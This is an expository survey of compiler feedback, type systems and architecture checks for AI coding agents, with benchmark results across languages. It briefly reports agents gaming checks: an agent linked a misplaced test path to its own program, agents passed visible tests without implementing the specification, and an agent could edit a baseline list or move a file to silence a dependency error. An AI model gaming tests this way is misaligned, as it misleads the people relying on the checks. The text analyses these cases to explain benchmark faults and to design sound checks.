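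One exercise asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to *n*. Without the constrainer, Gemma 2 2B called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it below. With the constrainer, the model wrote `is` but couldn't write the rest of the name, because no such function existed yet. It completed the name as `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time. The constrainer would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without it.

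The constrainer also doesn't support imports or programmer-defined types such as the shop's `OrderId` and `PaidOrder`, so it could not enforce rules 1 and 2.

If the constrainer's incompleteness is the cause, training a model to avoid the features it doesn't support should help. Biagiola and colleagues tried this by rewarding two models for programs that the constrainer accepts. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B improved from 72.3% to 77.6% with the constraint, but still scored higher without the constraint, at 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because its unconstrained generation got worse.

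A complete constrainer is a more direct test, and it is practical for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, if it checks only syntax. With one, Gemma 2 2B produced exactly the right file in 48.1% of attempts, compared with 31.3% when writing freely. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, stayed at 62.5%. The researchers then made the constrainer reject a space before an equals sign, so a model had to write `port= 80` instead of `port = 80`. The two lines mean the same, but Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments did no harm. A gap in the constrainer can therefore make most attempts fail if it rules out something the model almost always writes, even a space.

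Constrained decoding would have other drawbacks even if it were complete. It needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which commercial providers generally do not expose. It also does not explain the error to the model or let it revise earlier code. In the Rust function that reads a message header after deleting it, the line that creates `tag` needs to change, but a constrainer could only block the later line that uses `tag`.

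### Compiling a program before it is finished

In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the type-constrained method, published an alternative called generative compilation. It runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the code while the model is still writing it. The compiler would normally reject any unfinished program, if only for its open brackets, so the researchers wrote a tool, called a sealor, that closes the program first.

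Suppose a model has written this much of a function for the shop:

```rust
fn dispatch(order: UnpaidOrder, express: bool) -> Label {
    if express {
        shipping::ship(order);
```

Following the published rules, a sealor would turn it into something like this:

```rust
fn dispatch(order: UnpaidOrder, express: bool) -> Label {
    if express {
        shipping::ship(order);  // error: expected `PaidOrder`
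        panic!()
    } else {
        panic!()
    }
    hole()
}
```

The sealor keeps each finished statement and fills the gaps with placeholders. `panic!()` stops a program, so the compiler requires nothing after it in that branch. The compiler accepts a call to `hole()` as a value of any type, in this case a `Label`. The sealed program is never run, only checked by the compiler, which here finds that the code ships an unpaid order.

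The software then translates the error's position back to the unfinished program, adds the error and that program to the prompt, and has the model start the file again. The model never sees the placeholders. The method works with commercial models because it requires only reading their text as it arrives.

The most important requirement is that the sealor must never cause the compiler to reject a program that the model could still complete. Let *L* be the set of programs that compile, *c* the unfinished program, *w* a possible continuation and *S*(*c*) the sealed program. The requirement is:

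`if c followed by some w is in L, then S(c) is in L`

So if the compiler rejects *S*(*c*), no continuation can rescue *c*. This is completeness, applied to unfinished programs.

Like blocking `isPalindrome`, a false rejection would make the model throw away good code, and it would also give the model a misleading error message. Missing a real error is less serious, because a later check or the final compilation will catch it. Constrained decoding must set the opposite priority because it cannot take back a token. If it accepts one that leads to a dead end, it can never reach a valid program. For a language with rules as rich as Rust's, no algorithm can avoid both false rejections and missed errors in every case.

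The sealor meets the requirement by imposing fewer conditions than the finished program would. The compiler checks each finished statement in the same context as in any completed version, and the placeholders add no conditions. Some errors depend on code the model has not written yet, such as a call to a function that may be defined further down. The software ignores these until the file ends, so a Rust version of the palindrome program would pass.

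Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved completeness for Featherweight Rust, a small model of the language, and checked the proof by computer. They also proved that in this model the sealor misses no errors if the program stops right after a complete statement, because the sealed program is then itself a valid way to finish. For full Rust, they give informal arguments for each language feature and rely on 329 automated tests. The sealor has only about 5,000 lines of code, because the Rust compiler still does the checking.

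### How much earlier errors helped

The researchers compared no compiler feedback, feedback after each file, and feedback both during writing and after each file. They tested seven models on two kinds of task. The first was to translate C libraries into Rust, file by file. It used the 20 hardest of 100 libraries, those left after GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 had solved about 80 without feedback. The second was to complete 30 small command-line programs using library functions that had changed in the previous six months, so that the models' training was likely to be out of date. A fixed program decided when to compile and what to send back, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the timing of the feedback.

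On average, 65.9% of outputs had compiler errors without feedback, 20.7% with feedback after each file and 13.1% with feedback during writing. Feedback during writing gave the lower error rate in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task and tied in the other. Nine of the improvements were statistically significant.

The effect on whether programs passed their tests was less consistent:

| Model | Translation, feedback after each file | Translation, feedback during writing | Changed libraries, feedback after each file | Changed libraries, feedback during writing |
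|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.0% | 62.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 61.0% | 61.8% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.4% | 52.2% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 39.9% | 53.9% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 54.8% | 53.1% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Averaged over all 14 combinations, 26% of outputs passed without feedback, 60% with feedback after each file and 63% with feedback during writing. So most of the benefit came from having compiler errors at all, and getting them earlier added about three points. Some of the differences are also very small. Each model attempted the 30 programs twice, so the gain for Opus 4.8 with changed libraries is one output out of 60. The gain for GLM 5.2 is 11 outputs, which is much harder to dismiss.

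The strongest models' translations had few compiler errors left. With feedback during writing, 97.4% of Opus 4.8's translations compiled but only 62.3% passed the tests, so about a third had errors that the compiler could not detect, however early it ran.

Generative compilation reduced delay much more than it improved correctness. The researchers replayed 961 files with compiler errors at 50 tokens per second, a typical speed for current models. They counted the lines between the location the compiler gives for the first error and the point at which the error was reported. The median was 3 lines for generative compilation, 14 for a simpler version that checked only completed functions, and 89 for compiling the finished file. On average, generative compilation reported the error a third of the way through the file, so the model could have avoided writing the rest.

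In one of the changed-library tasks, Opus 4.8 was writing a function to validate security certificates. It stored a reference to a temporary object that Rust would free at the end of the same statement. The model received the compiler error after about four lines of the 32-line function. On the next attempt, it put the object in its own variable, and the finished program was correct.

Early reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 error messages compared with 13.8 for finished files. In a finished file, one mistake can produce many errors, and some translation reports contained several hundred. But a full report lets the model fix several unrelated mistakes at once. Feedback after each file repaired more outputs per attempt until the fourth attempt, when feedback during writing moved ahead.

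Interrupting the models also saved time: feedback during writing added 135 seconds per task on average, compared with 233 for feedback after each file. The saving came mostly from models that needed many attempts. The average time per translation fell from 879 seconds to 357 for Qwen 3.5 9B but hardly changed for Opus 4.8. However, the weaker models often wrote the same faulty code again after an early error. Qwen 3.5 9B needed more than ten restarts in 40.9% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT 5.3 Codex.

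### The interfaces were already there

In both tasks, the models had to fill in a Rust skeleton that already contained the data structures and function signatures, and they were told not to change the signatures. For the translations, the researchers tested each generated file with correct reference versions of the other files. The models therefore only had to conform to design decisions that somebody else had made.

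This makes the experiment useful evidence about one kind of cross-module mistake. Type mismatches interrupted the models most often, making up 38% of error reports in translation and 37% with changed libraries. The second most common error was accessing nonexistent fields in translation (9.5%) and calling functions with the wrong number of arguments with changed libraries (18.1%). These are typical mistakes in using an interface that somebody else designed, and the models' final code contained fewer of them when the errors arrived early.

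But the experiment provides no evidence about choosing an interface. If the shop's skeleton exposed the first payment provider's receipt to every module, rule 6 would not hold even before the model wrote anything, and the compiler would report no error.

### How fast can a checker respond?

Generative compilation runs the compiler while the model keeps writing, and each new check uses the newest version of the program. The slower the check, the more code the model writes before it receives an error. This delay hardly mattered in the Rust replay, which used small projects. The software reported errors 33.3% of the way through a file on average, compared with 32.7% if checking had taken no time.

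Large programs can take more than a minute to compile. According to Microsoft (2025), a full build of the code editor VS Code took 89 seconds with the TypeScript 6.0 compiler. A model generating 50 tokens per second would write about 4,500 tokens in that time. A preview of TypeScript 7.0 took 8.7 seconds, enough time for about 440 tokens. For Sentry, an error-monitoring program, the build time fell from 133 seconds to 16.

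Microsoft released TypeScript 7.0 on 8 July 2026, and *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (Rosenwasser, 2026) describes it as ten times faster than the previous version. The earlier compiler was a JavaScript program. Microsoft translated its code into Go, which compiles to native machine code, and let several threads work on the same data in parallel (Microsoft, *Announcing TypeScript 7.0 RC*, 2026).

All of these timings come from Microsoft and are for full builds, which are close to the worst case. After a small edit, a compiler can reuse most of its earlier results, which Microsoft says makes builds of large projects feel almost instantaneous. An agent that edits a few lines at a time could then check a large TypeScript project after every edit with little waiting.

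Faster checking would not remove the longest delays in the Rust experiment. In the slowest quarter of cases, the error arrived at least 25 lines late. About 90% of those errors involved a name, import or function that the compiler could not find. The model might still define the missing item later in the file, so the software had to wait for more code before it could report an error.

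## Do coding agents perform better in statically typed languages?

The experiments on compiler feedback kept the language fixed and varied how early the model received errors. A team starting a new project can also choose the language. Statically typed languages, such as Rust, Java and TypeScript, check types before the program runs, while dynamically typed languages, such as Python, Ruby and JavaScript, do not. If getting errors early helps agents, they should do better in statically typed languages.

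Measurements so far don't show that coding agents perform better in statically typed languages. Agents write small programs faster and more cheaply in Python, and neither statically nor dynamically typed languages have a consistent lead on larger tasks. But nearly all of these comparisons are between different languages, which differ in much more than their type systems, and hardly any follow a large program as it changes.

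### GitHub's argument and the 94% figure

In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Williams, a senior director at the code-hosting company, argues for types. Agents produce a lot of code that nobody on the team wrote, so subtle errors can go unnoticed. A type checker catches one common kind, a mismatch between what one part of a program returns and what another expects, regardless of who wrote either part.

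To support this, Williams cites a 2025 academic study in which 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. She then asks readers to imagine 94% of their failures going away. The figure matches the one from Mündler and colleagues, who developed the type-constrained decoding described earlier, but most failures in their study were not compilation errors.

The study's tables imply that compilation errors made up between 8% and 36% of the failed programs across six models and two exercise collections. For example, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 636 TypeScript functions for the HumanEval exercises. About 130 of them failed, but only 17 of those failed to compile. Even if removing a compilation error always produced a correct function, about 113 failures would remain.

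The 94% figure also includes type errors whether or not they reflect a bug in the program's behaviour. In one exercise, Gemma 2 9B added numbers to an empty list. TypeScript had inferred that the list could never contain anything, so it rejected the line that added a number, which JavaScript would have run without trouble. In another, the type error pointed to a real bug. Gemma 2 2B called `split` without a separator, which splits the text at spaces in Python but returns it as a single piece in JavaScript.

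GitHub also reports that TypeScript became the most used language on its site in August 2025, with 66% more contributors than a year earlier. Williams attributes part of this growth to frameworks that create new projects in TypeScript by default. These figures only measure what developers use, so comparing how well agents perform would require testing them on the same task in several languages.

### A small Git in 15 setups

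*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* reports one such comparison, which Endoh ran in March 2026. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write a small version of Git, the program developers use to record the history of their code, in 13 languages. He tested Python and Ruby both with and without a type checker, which brought the total to 15 setups. In the first phase, the agent built four commands from a written specification, and in the second, it added four more. Endoh ran each phase 20 times per setup, for a total of 600 runs.

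These are the averages for 12 of the setups, with both phases added together:

| Setup | Time | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Ruby with the Steep type checker | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |
| Python | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with the mypy type checker | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| JavaScript | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| TypeScript | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| Go | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
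| Rust | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Java | 115 s | $0.50 | 303 |
| Perl | 130 s | $0.55 | 315 |
| Lua | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| Haskell | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |

In Endoh's results, the statically typed languages took from 1.4 times (Go) to 2.4 times (Haskell) as long as Ruby. Endoh summarizes them as 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive, but the 2.6 matches Ruby with Steep, a dynamic language with a type checker added.

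Endoh also writes that dynamic languages were consistently faster, but in his table Perl and Lua, which are both dynamic, took longer than Go, Rust and Java. His result applies to Ruby, Python and JavaScript rather than to dynamic languages in general. He points out that models have seen a great deal of code in all three, and that a small program in any of them can be a single file with no build configuration. He also discloses that he is one of Ruby's developers.

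The setups with an added type checker are more informative because the language stays the same. Strict mypy requires type annotations throughout a Python program and reports any inconsistency. It raised the cost by 50%, the time by 68% and the length of the program by 39%. The agent also went back and forth with its tools about 21 times instead of 13. These increases come from writing the annotations, running the checker and responding to the errors it reports. Steep more than doubled the cost of Ruby, and Endoh suspects that the model was less familiar with Steep than with mypy. If so, part of the added cost of a type checker comes from the model's unfamiliarity with that particular tool.

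Build configuration explains some of the other gaps. TypeScript took 1.9 times as long as JavaScript in the first phase, when the agent started with an empty directory, and 1.4 times as long in the second, when the project already existed. The time for OCaml, a statically typed language, fell from 81 seconds to 47, close to JavaScript's 45. The gap between Python with and without mypy did not shrink. It was 1.6 times in the first phase and 1.7 times in the second.

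### Faults in the test script

Three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh suggested that difficult features such as Rust's ownership might add work for an agent, but said the failures could be a coincidence.

A programmer who examined the benchmark's scripts later in 2026 found that a script error had caused the Rust failures. One test looked for the finished program one directory too high, where no such file existed. The agent in the first Go run then got around the problem by creating a link at that location to its own program. From then on, the test ran that Go program whichever language it was supposed to be testing. When the programmer tested the Rust programs directly, they all passed.

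Two other tests passed regardless of the value they were meant to check. One checked whether a new commit recorded its parent correctly but reported a pass either way. The agents could also read all the tests while they worked, and many of the programs passed them without implementing large parts of the specification.

The near-perfect pass rates are therefore weak evidence of which programs were correct. The times and costs are real, but they measure the effort of passing a thin set of tests. This puts type checkers at a disadvantage. If mypy makes the agent handle a missing value that no test tries, the extra work adds to the cost without improving the test results. Endoh accepts that the dynamically typed programs may contain type errors in code that the tests never ran. He argues that type errors are among the easiest bugs to fix, and that an agent that often made them would make logic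 errors about as often.

### Two larger programs

The same programmer then compared many languages on two harder tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without internet access. The first task was to write a decoder for Zstandard, a data compression format, from its official specification. The agents never saw the tests. The programmer ran each language at two settings, medium and ultra, the latter of which lets the agent do much more work.

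At the medium setting, the mainstream dynamic languages as a group scored higher and cost less than the static ones. At the ultra setting, the results were mixed, though a couple of static languages did best and there were more static than dynamic languages among the better results. Someone who tested only one setting could have reported a clear pattern that the other didn't support.

The second task was to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This was a much larger job, and most of the ultra runs took more than 12 hours. The agents worked with one set of tests, and the programmer scored them on another. Again, neither class of language dominated. A reader of a draft had predicted that dynamic languages would win on small tasks and static ones would overtake them as programs grew. The results didn't support that, but the two tasks differed in too many other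 ways to be a good test of the effect of size.

The model tended to do better on both tasks in popular languages than in obscure languages or assembly language. A single gap in its knowledge could lower a language's score considerably. In Clojure, a dynamic language, 36 of the 40 medium-effort Zstandard programs failed some tests because they used a conversion that breaks for byte values from 128 to 255.

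Hidden tests still miss some errors that a strict compiler prevents. A quick search of the Pandoc programs found memory errors in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. In one C program, a truncated table could make the program read memory outside its own data. Safe Rust rules out such reads, partly through runtime checks. The scores didn't count these errors, and finding and fixing them would have made the C and C++ programs much more expensive than the Rust ones. C and C++ are also statically typed, so statically typed languages differ greatly in which errors they rule out.

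The programmer calls these experiments rough. Coding agents set them up and made over 100 mistakes that needed fixing. For example, some languages had outdated compilers or lacked standard tools, and the first assembly programs were C programs that the agents had compiled. More mistakes probably remain. A third task, implementing a board game, was so hard that agents scored close to zero in every language. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that one class of language is always better for agents, but they can't show which individual language is best because they used one model and had only two usable tasks.

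### Why OCaml costs more than Python

Customers pay for tokens, so token use is a natural measure of effort. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 programming contest problems in one dynamically typed language, Python, and three statically typed ones, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 steps and ten minutes per problem.

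Accuracy varied little by language for most of the models. GLM 5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved at least 92% of the problems in every language. The main exception was Gemma 4 26B, which solved 62% in OCaml and 82% to 86% in the other languages.

To compare token costs, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that separates the effect of the language from the effect of the problem. In simplified form, it assumes that:

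`log(tokens) = baseline(problem) + shift(language) + noise`

Each problem has its own baseline, which is higher for harder problems, but the shift is the same for every problem. Because the formula uses logarithms, adding the shift multiplies the number of tokens by a constant. For Qwen 3.6, the constant for OCaml was 1.69, so a problem that takes 1,000 tokens in Python would typically take about 1,690 in OCaml.

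Every model attempted the same problems in all four languages, so no language had an easier set. Fitting a baseline for each problem mainly makes the estimates more precise, because the differences between problems are very large. They accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation that the language didn't explain. These were the estimated costs relative to Python:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
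| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

These ratios describe a typical problem. Totals can look different because a few very hard problems use most of the tokens. The researchers also divided all the tokens a model used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of problems it solved. By this measure, Sonnet used the most tokens in Python, at 6,099 per solved problem compared with 4,534 in Rust. Gemma used the most in OCaml, followed by Python. Python's advantage therefore depends on the measure, but these totals don't show that Python is worse, since a handful of problems could easily change them.

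Program length can't explain why agents used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, though people often attribute the extra tokens in typed languages to type declarations. For Gemma, Qwen and GLM, the median total, including all the reasoning and failed versions, was 6,706 tokens for OCaml and 2,548 for Python. The finished program was only a small part of that. The median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, compared with 190 for Python, and it was about as long as Java's (276) and shorter than Rust's (303).

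Much of the rest went into recovering from errors. When Gemma was stuck on an OCaml problem, 92% of its failed versions did not compile. In 31% of the steps that left it stuck, it had gone back to a version it had already tried. On one problem, it was stuck for 14 steps in a row, cycling through the same type errors. The compiler's early feedback was of little use until Gemma worked out what one of the errors meant, after which the same algorithm compiled and passed every test.

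The likely reason is that models are trained on so little OCaml. Companies rarely publish their training data, but The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Java is the best comparison for separating the effect of types from that of training data, because it is statically typed and as plentiful as Python. It cost between 15% less and 34% more than Python, depending on the model. This is consistent with types adding a modest cost, but Java also differs from Python in the length of its programs and in needing a separate compilation step.

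Some of the extra work agents do in typed languages comes from also writing Python. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones. Sonnet took 23 steps to explore one OCaml problem in Python before writing an OCaml solution that passed on its first attempt.

Contest problems are also a poor test of the benefits of types, because the whole program fits in one file and nobody changes it afterwards. It has no separate modules, such as one for payments, whose programmer and callers might disagree about what "paid" means.

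### Results from existing repositories

Benchmarks built from real projects come closer to ordinary development. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages. In each task, an agent receives a bug report or similar request and the project's code from before developers addressed it. The agent has to make the new tests pass without breaking the old ones.

*SWE-Trail* (2026), which compares ways of training coding agents, gives results by language. Its best agent solved 75% of the tasks in Rust, 73% in Java, 72% in PHP, 71% in JavaScript, 69% in both C and C++, 64% in Ruby, 61% in TypeScript and 37% in Go. With every task counted equally, it solved 64% in the six statically typed languages and 69% in the three dynamic ones. Without Go, the figure for static languages would be 71%, higher than for dynamic ones.

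Go's low score may reflect the difficulty of the Go projects in the benchmark rather than the language itself. SWE-bench's 2025 announcement of the collection includes results for each project from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. In Go, it solved two of the 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server, and three of the five from Terraform. In Rust, it solved two of seven tasks from one project and all five from another. Success rates varied more between projects in the same language than between languages. The benchmark's developer also checked whether fix length explained the differences between languages, but Rust had the highest success rate even though its fixes were longer than average.

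Other benchmarks give very different rankings. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) covers six languages. *LoLBench* (2026) tests larger development tasks on big software systems. *APEX-SWE* (2026) includes 100 debugging tasks in five languages.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual, best agent in *SWE-Trail* | Tasks solved | Rust, 75.2% | Go, 37.3% |
| *SWE-Nexus* | Tasks solved, average of all agents | Java, 37.1% | JavaScript, 12.7% |
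| *LoLBench*, without C# (two tasks) | New tests passed, average of all agents | C/C++, 48.5% | Java, 6.0% |
| *APEX-SWE*, debugging tasks | Tasks solved, average of all models | Python, 27.3% | Java, 10.0% |

Java comes first in one benchmark and last in two. Its type system is the same in all three, so something else must account for most of the difference. In *APEX-SWE*, the Java tasks all come from one platform, whose style of programming was difficult for the models. *APEX-SWE* attributes the low TypeScript score of 12.1% to strict type checking, which it argues gets in the way of debugging. That's possible, since an agent may have to satisfy the type checker before it can run a half-finished experiment. But the benchmark had only 25 TypeScript tasks, the explanation was not tested, and C++, which also has static types, scored 20.0%.

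Small samples make such rankings even less reliable. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 Python tasks and 15% of 60 Go tasks. The 95% confidence intervals, 24–48% and 7–23%, nearly overlap even though one rate is more than twice the other.

The choice of model can matter more than the language. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tests models on large refactorings, which change a program's structure but not its behaviour. In Rust, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 63.6% of the tasks and Kimi K2.5 completed 18.2%. In TypeScript, Sonnet completed 53.6% and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. The paper suggests that differences in training data are responsible. Within each language, every model worked with the same compiler, so the language's strictness alone can't explain the gaps.

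Success rates also depend on the agent program that runs the model. GPT-5.2 completed 21.8% of the refactorings with one agent program and 41.2% with another that had more tools. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Flash in seven agent programs and got success rates from 38.5% to 62.8%. They also found that in some tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent could access later versions of the project, including the developers' own fix. They removed these, but older results may include solutions that an agent had looked up.

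The benchmark also has few unsolved tasks left. According to LLM Reference's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Multilingual*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved 96.6% of the tasks. That leaves about ten across nine languages, too few to reveal much about any one language. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 2,132 tasks in eight languages, each with a human difficulty rating, so researchers could use it to compare languages on tasks of similar difficulty. SWE-PolyBench also has repository tasks in several languages.

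Strong models may be becoming less dependent on a language's popularity. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of the 202 tasks in *Longtail-SWE* (2026) on the first attempt, and the tasks span 13 languages that other benchmarks seldom cover. If lack of training data explains much of OCaml's overhead, that overhead may shrink as models improve. Overhead from the types themselves, such as the time to write annotations, would be more likely to stay.

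### Adding types to an existing program

Comparing languages will never fully separate the effect of types from the effects of other differences between the languages. A better experiment would give the same agents typed and untyped versions of one existing program, with the same tests. TypeScript would suit this well, because removing the types from most TypeScript code leaves working JavaScript.

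Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds types to an existing project and tests whether agents then make fewer mistakes. Endoh's runs with mypy changed only the types, but the agent started from nothing and wrote about 300 lines. *AgenticTyper* (2026) uses agents to add types to old projects. Its planned evaluation covers how much of the code gets types, whether the types are right and how much cleanup they need, but not whether agents make fewer mistakes in the typed version.

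This gap is serious because types should help most with later changes. If an agent adds the `Disputed` form of payment to the shop, exhaustiveness checking lists the places that need a new branch, while in plain JavaScript the agent would have to search for them. A 300-line program has few such places, and an agent can read them all. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the median fix changes ten lines, and in most projects the typical fix touches only one file, so even tasks from large programs seldom test this benefit of types.

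The closest evidence comes from one company's codebase, which contains both Python and TypeScript. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that while the company's agents used Claude Opus, 46 of 95 Python changes were fixes (48.4%), compared with 20 of 48 TypeScript changes (41.7%). Because the samples are small, the uncertainty on this seven-point gap is roughly 17 points either way, and the paper reports that the gap isn't statistically significant.

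The company then switched to a GLM model running on its own computers. The share of fixes rose to 86.8% in Python but only 63.3% in TypeScript. The researchers attribute the difference to the TypeScript compiler, which reported some of the weaker model's errors while it was still working, so it corrected them before they could become separate fixes. This suggests that types may help a weaker model more. But the Python and TypeScript code presumably do different jobs, and the work may have changed between the two periods. The number of fixes also depends on how people divide and label their changes.

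Evidence from human programmers doesn't settle the question either. According to *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), Bogner and Merkel found that TypeScript projects had better and more understandable code than JavaScript projects, but not significantly fewer bugs. One suggested reason is that type annotations also act as documentation. This could apply to agents too, since a model reads a function's signature before calling it. An experiment on agents would therefore need a third version of the program, with type annotations but no type checking, to show whether agents benefit from reading the types or from the checker's errors.

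## Can linters and dependency checks enforce a software architecture?

A type checker accepts a call if the types match, no matter which module makes it. Suppose an agent needs customers' addresses for parcel labels. It imports the database library into the shipping module and writes a correctly typed query. The program compiles and prints the right labels, but it breaks rule 3, which allows only the storage module to access the database.

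Linters and dependency checks work well for catching imports that somebody has already decided to forbid. They can report a forbidden import within seconds because it is visible in the source code. They are much less help in deciding what to forbid, and a team can spend months acting on their reports without getting a better design.

### Matching patterns in a syntax tree

The simplest way to find forbidden code is to search the text, but a search for `.then(` also finds comments that mention it. A linter therefore usually parses each file into a syntax tree first. Each node of the tree represents a piece of the program, such as a function call, and its children represent the parts of that piece. Take this line:

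```typescript
loadOrder(id).then(ship);
```

At the top of its tree is a call. The function being called is the property `then` of the object `loadOrder(id)`, and the argument is `ship`. A linter rule describes a shape that such nodes may have. For Tree-sitter, a widely used parser, a rule against calls to `then` could look like this:

```
(call_expression
  function: (member_expression
    property: (property_identifier) @name)
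  (#eq? @name "then"))
```

This pattern matches calls to a property named `then`, even if they are spread over five lines. JavaScript programmers normally use `then` to wait for a result that arrives later, but the pattern compares only the code's shape and names, so it would also report an unrelated method with the same name. It would miss `loadOrder(id)["then"](ship)`, which does the same thing as the original line. The rule is therefore neither sound nor complete, though it would catch nearly all the calls that people actually write.

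### Comparing imports with a plan

A dependency check reads the import statements in every file and builds a graph in which each file is a node with an arrow to every file or library it imports. The check then compares these arrows with the ones the programmers allow.

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan described this kind of comparison in 1995 and called it a software reflexion model. An engineer draws the modules and the expected arrows between them, and assigns each source file to a module. A tool then combines the arrows between files into arrows between modules and shows where the drawing and the code differ. For the shop, the drawing would have an arrow from storage to the database but none from shipping to the database. The agent's import adds an arrow from shipping to the database in the code, so the engineer has to decide whether the code or the drawing is wrong.

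ArchUnit, for Java, and dependency-cruiser, for JavaScript and TypeScript, let programmers write the allowed or forbidden arrows as rules and check them automatically. If the shop were a TypeScript program that used the database library `pg`, this dependency-cruiser rule would cover rule 3:

```javascript
{
  name: "only-storage-uses-database",
  severity: "error",
  comment: "Call a function in src/storage instead. " +
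           "If none does what you need, add one there.",
  from: { path: "^src/", pathNot: "^src/storage/" },
  to: { path: "node_modules/pg/" }
}
```

`from` describes the importing file and `to` the imported one. When the agent adds the import to the shipping module, it could get an error like this:

```
error only-storage-uses-database:
  src/shipping/labels.ts → node_modules/pg/lib/index.js
  Call a function in src/storage instead.
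  If none does what you need, add one there.
```

The last two lines matter because the agent could remove the error in a bad way, such as by moving `labels.ts` into the storage folder. The check would then pass, but the storage module would be printing parcel labels.

The check tracks imports but not the data passed between modules. If the storage module exports its open database connection, the shipping module can import storage, which is allowed, and run any query through that connection. The code then breaks rule 3 even though every arrow in the graph is legal. To prevent this, programmers also have to keep the connection private to the storage module.

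A dependency rule would also miss the exposed payment receipt that breaks rule 6, because other modules can read its fields without importing the provider's library.

### Adopting a rule that the code already breaks

Teams often write down rules that their code already breaks. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) studied the instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. Agents load these files at the start of every session. The researchers found 184 dependency rules that a program could check, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written.

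In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One file had a rule against agents importing a standard library, `encoding/json`, in business code that already imported it in 107 places. The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18%, because the researchers' checker missed a violation in 5 of 40 sampled rules that seemed to hold.

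The same files were much more accurate about the locations of folders and files. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the 41,090 references to them were wrong. Developers seem to describe a project's actual layout but the dependencies they would like it to have. An agent in the `encoding/json` project reads one sentence telling it not to use the import and may then see dozens of examples of its use.

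If the team turned that sentence into an ordinary check, it would report 107 errors and block every merge until someone had fixed them all. The team needs a check that allows old violations and rejects new ones. Suppose two of the shop's files, `orders/report.ts` and `shipping/labels.ts`, already import the database library when the programmers adopt rule 3.

A team with two existing violations could set the check to allow at most two. But if someone repairs `report.ts` and an agent adds a query to `payments/refund.ts`, there are still two, and the check passes. If the check instead excused only a fixed list of the two old violations, it would catch the one in `refund.ts`, but it would still excuse `report.ts` after the repair, so the violation there could return unnoticed. Deleting each entry from the list once someone repairs the violation prevents this.

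Zhang (2026), in *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation*, writes this shrinking list as a set formula. Let *E* be the imports that the check finds now, *P* the forbidden imports, and *B* the old violations still on the list. The new violations are:

`N = (E ∩ P) \ B`

These are the imports that are both present and forbidden, leaving out those on the list. If *N* contains anything, the check rejects the change and keeps the list as it was. If *N* is empty, the check accepts the change and updates the list:

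`new B = B ∩ (E ∩ P)`

The new list keeps only the old violations that are still in the code. After `report.ts` is repaired, its import is no longer in *E*, so it is removed from *B*. If someone adds the import back, it is in *E* and *P* but not in *B*, so the check reports it as a new violation.

Zhang compared the three methods on 480 scenarios constructed by applying eight kinds of change to 60 places in the code of three projects. The count was right in 360 scenarios, the fixed list in 420 and the shrinking list in all 480. Zhang designed some of the changes to expose the weaknesses of the simpler methods, so the scores confirm the logic but don't show how often real teams swap violations or bring them back. Dependency-cruiser, which already has a mode that only removes entries from its list, also got all 480 right. ArchUnit can shrink its stored list too.

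The method works only if the agent cannot edit the list. Otherwise, the agent can remove an error by adding its own violation to the list, much as it can make a private field public. Zhang assumes that only an authorised process can change the rules and the list.

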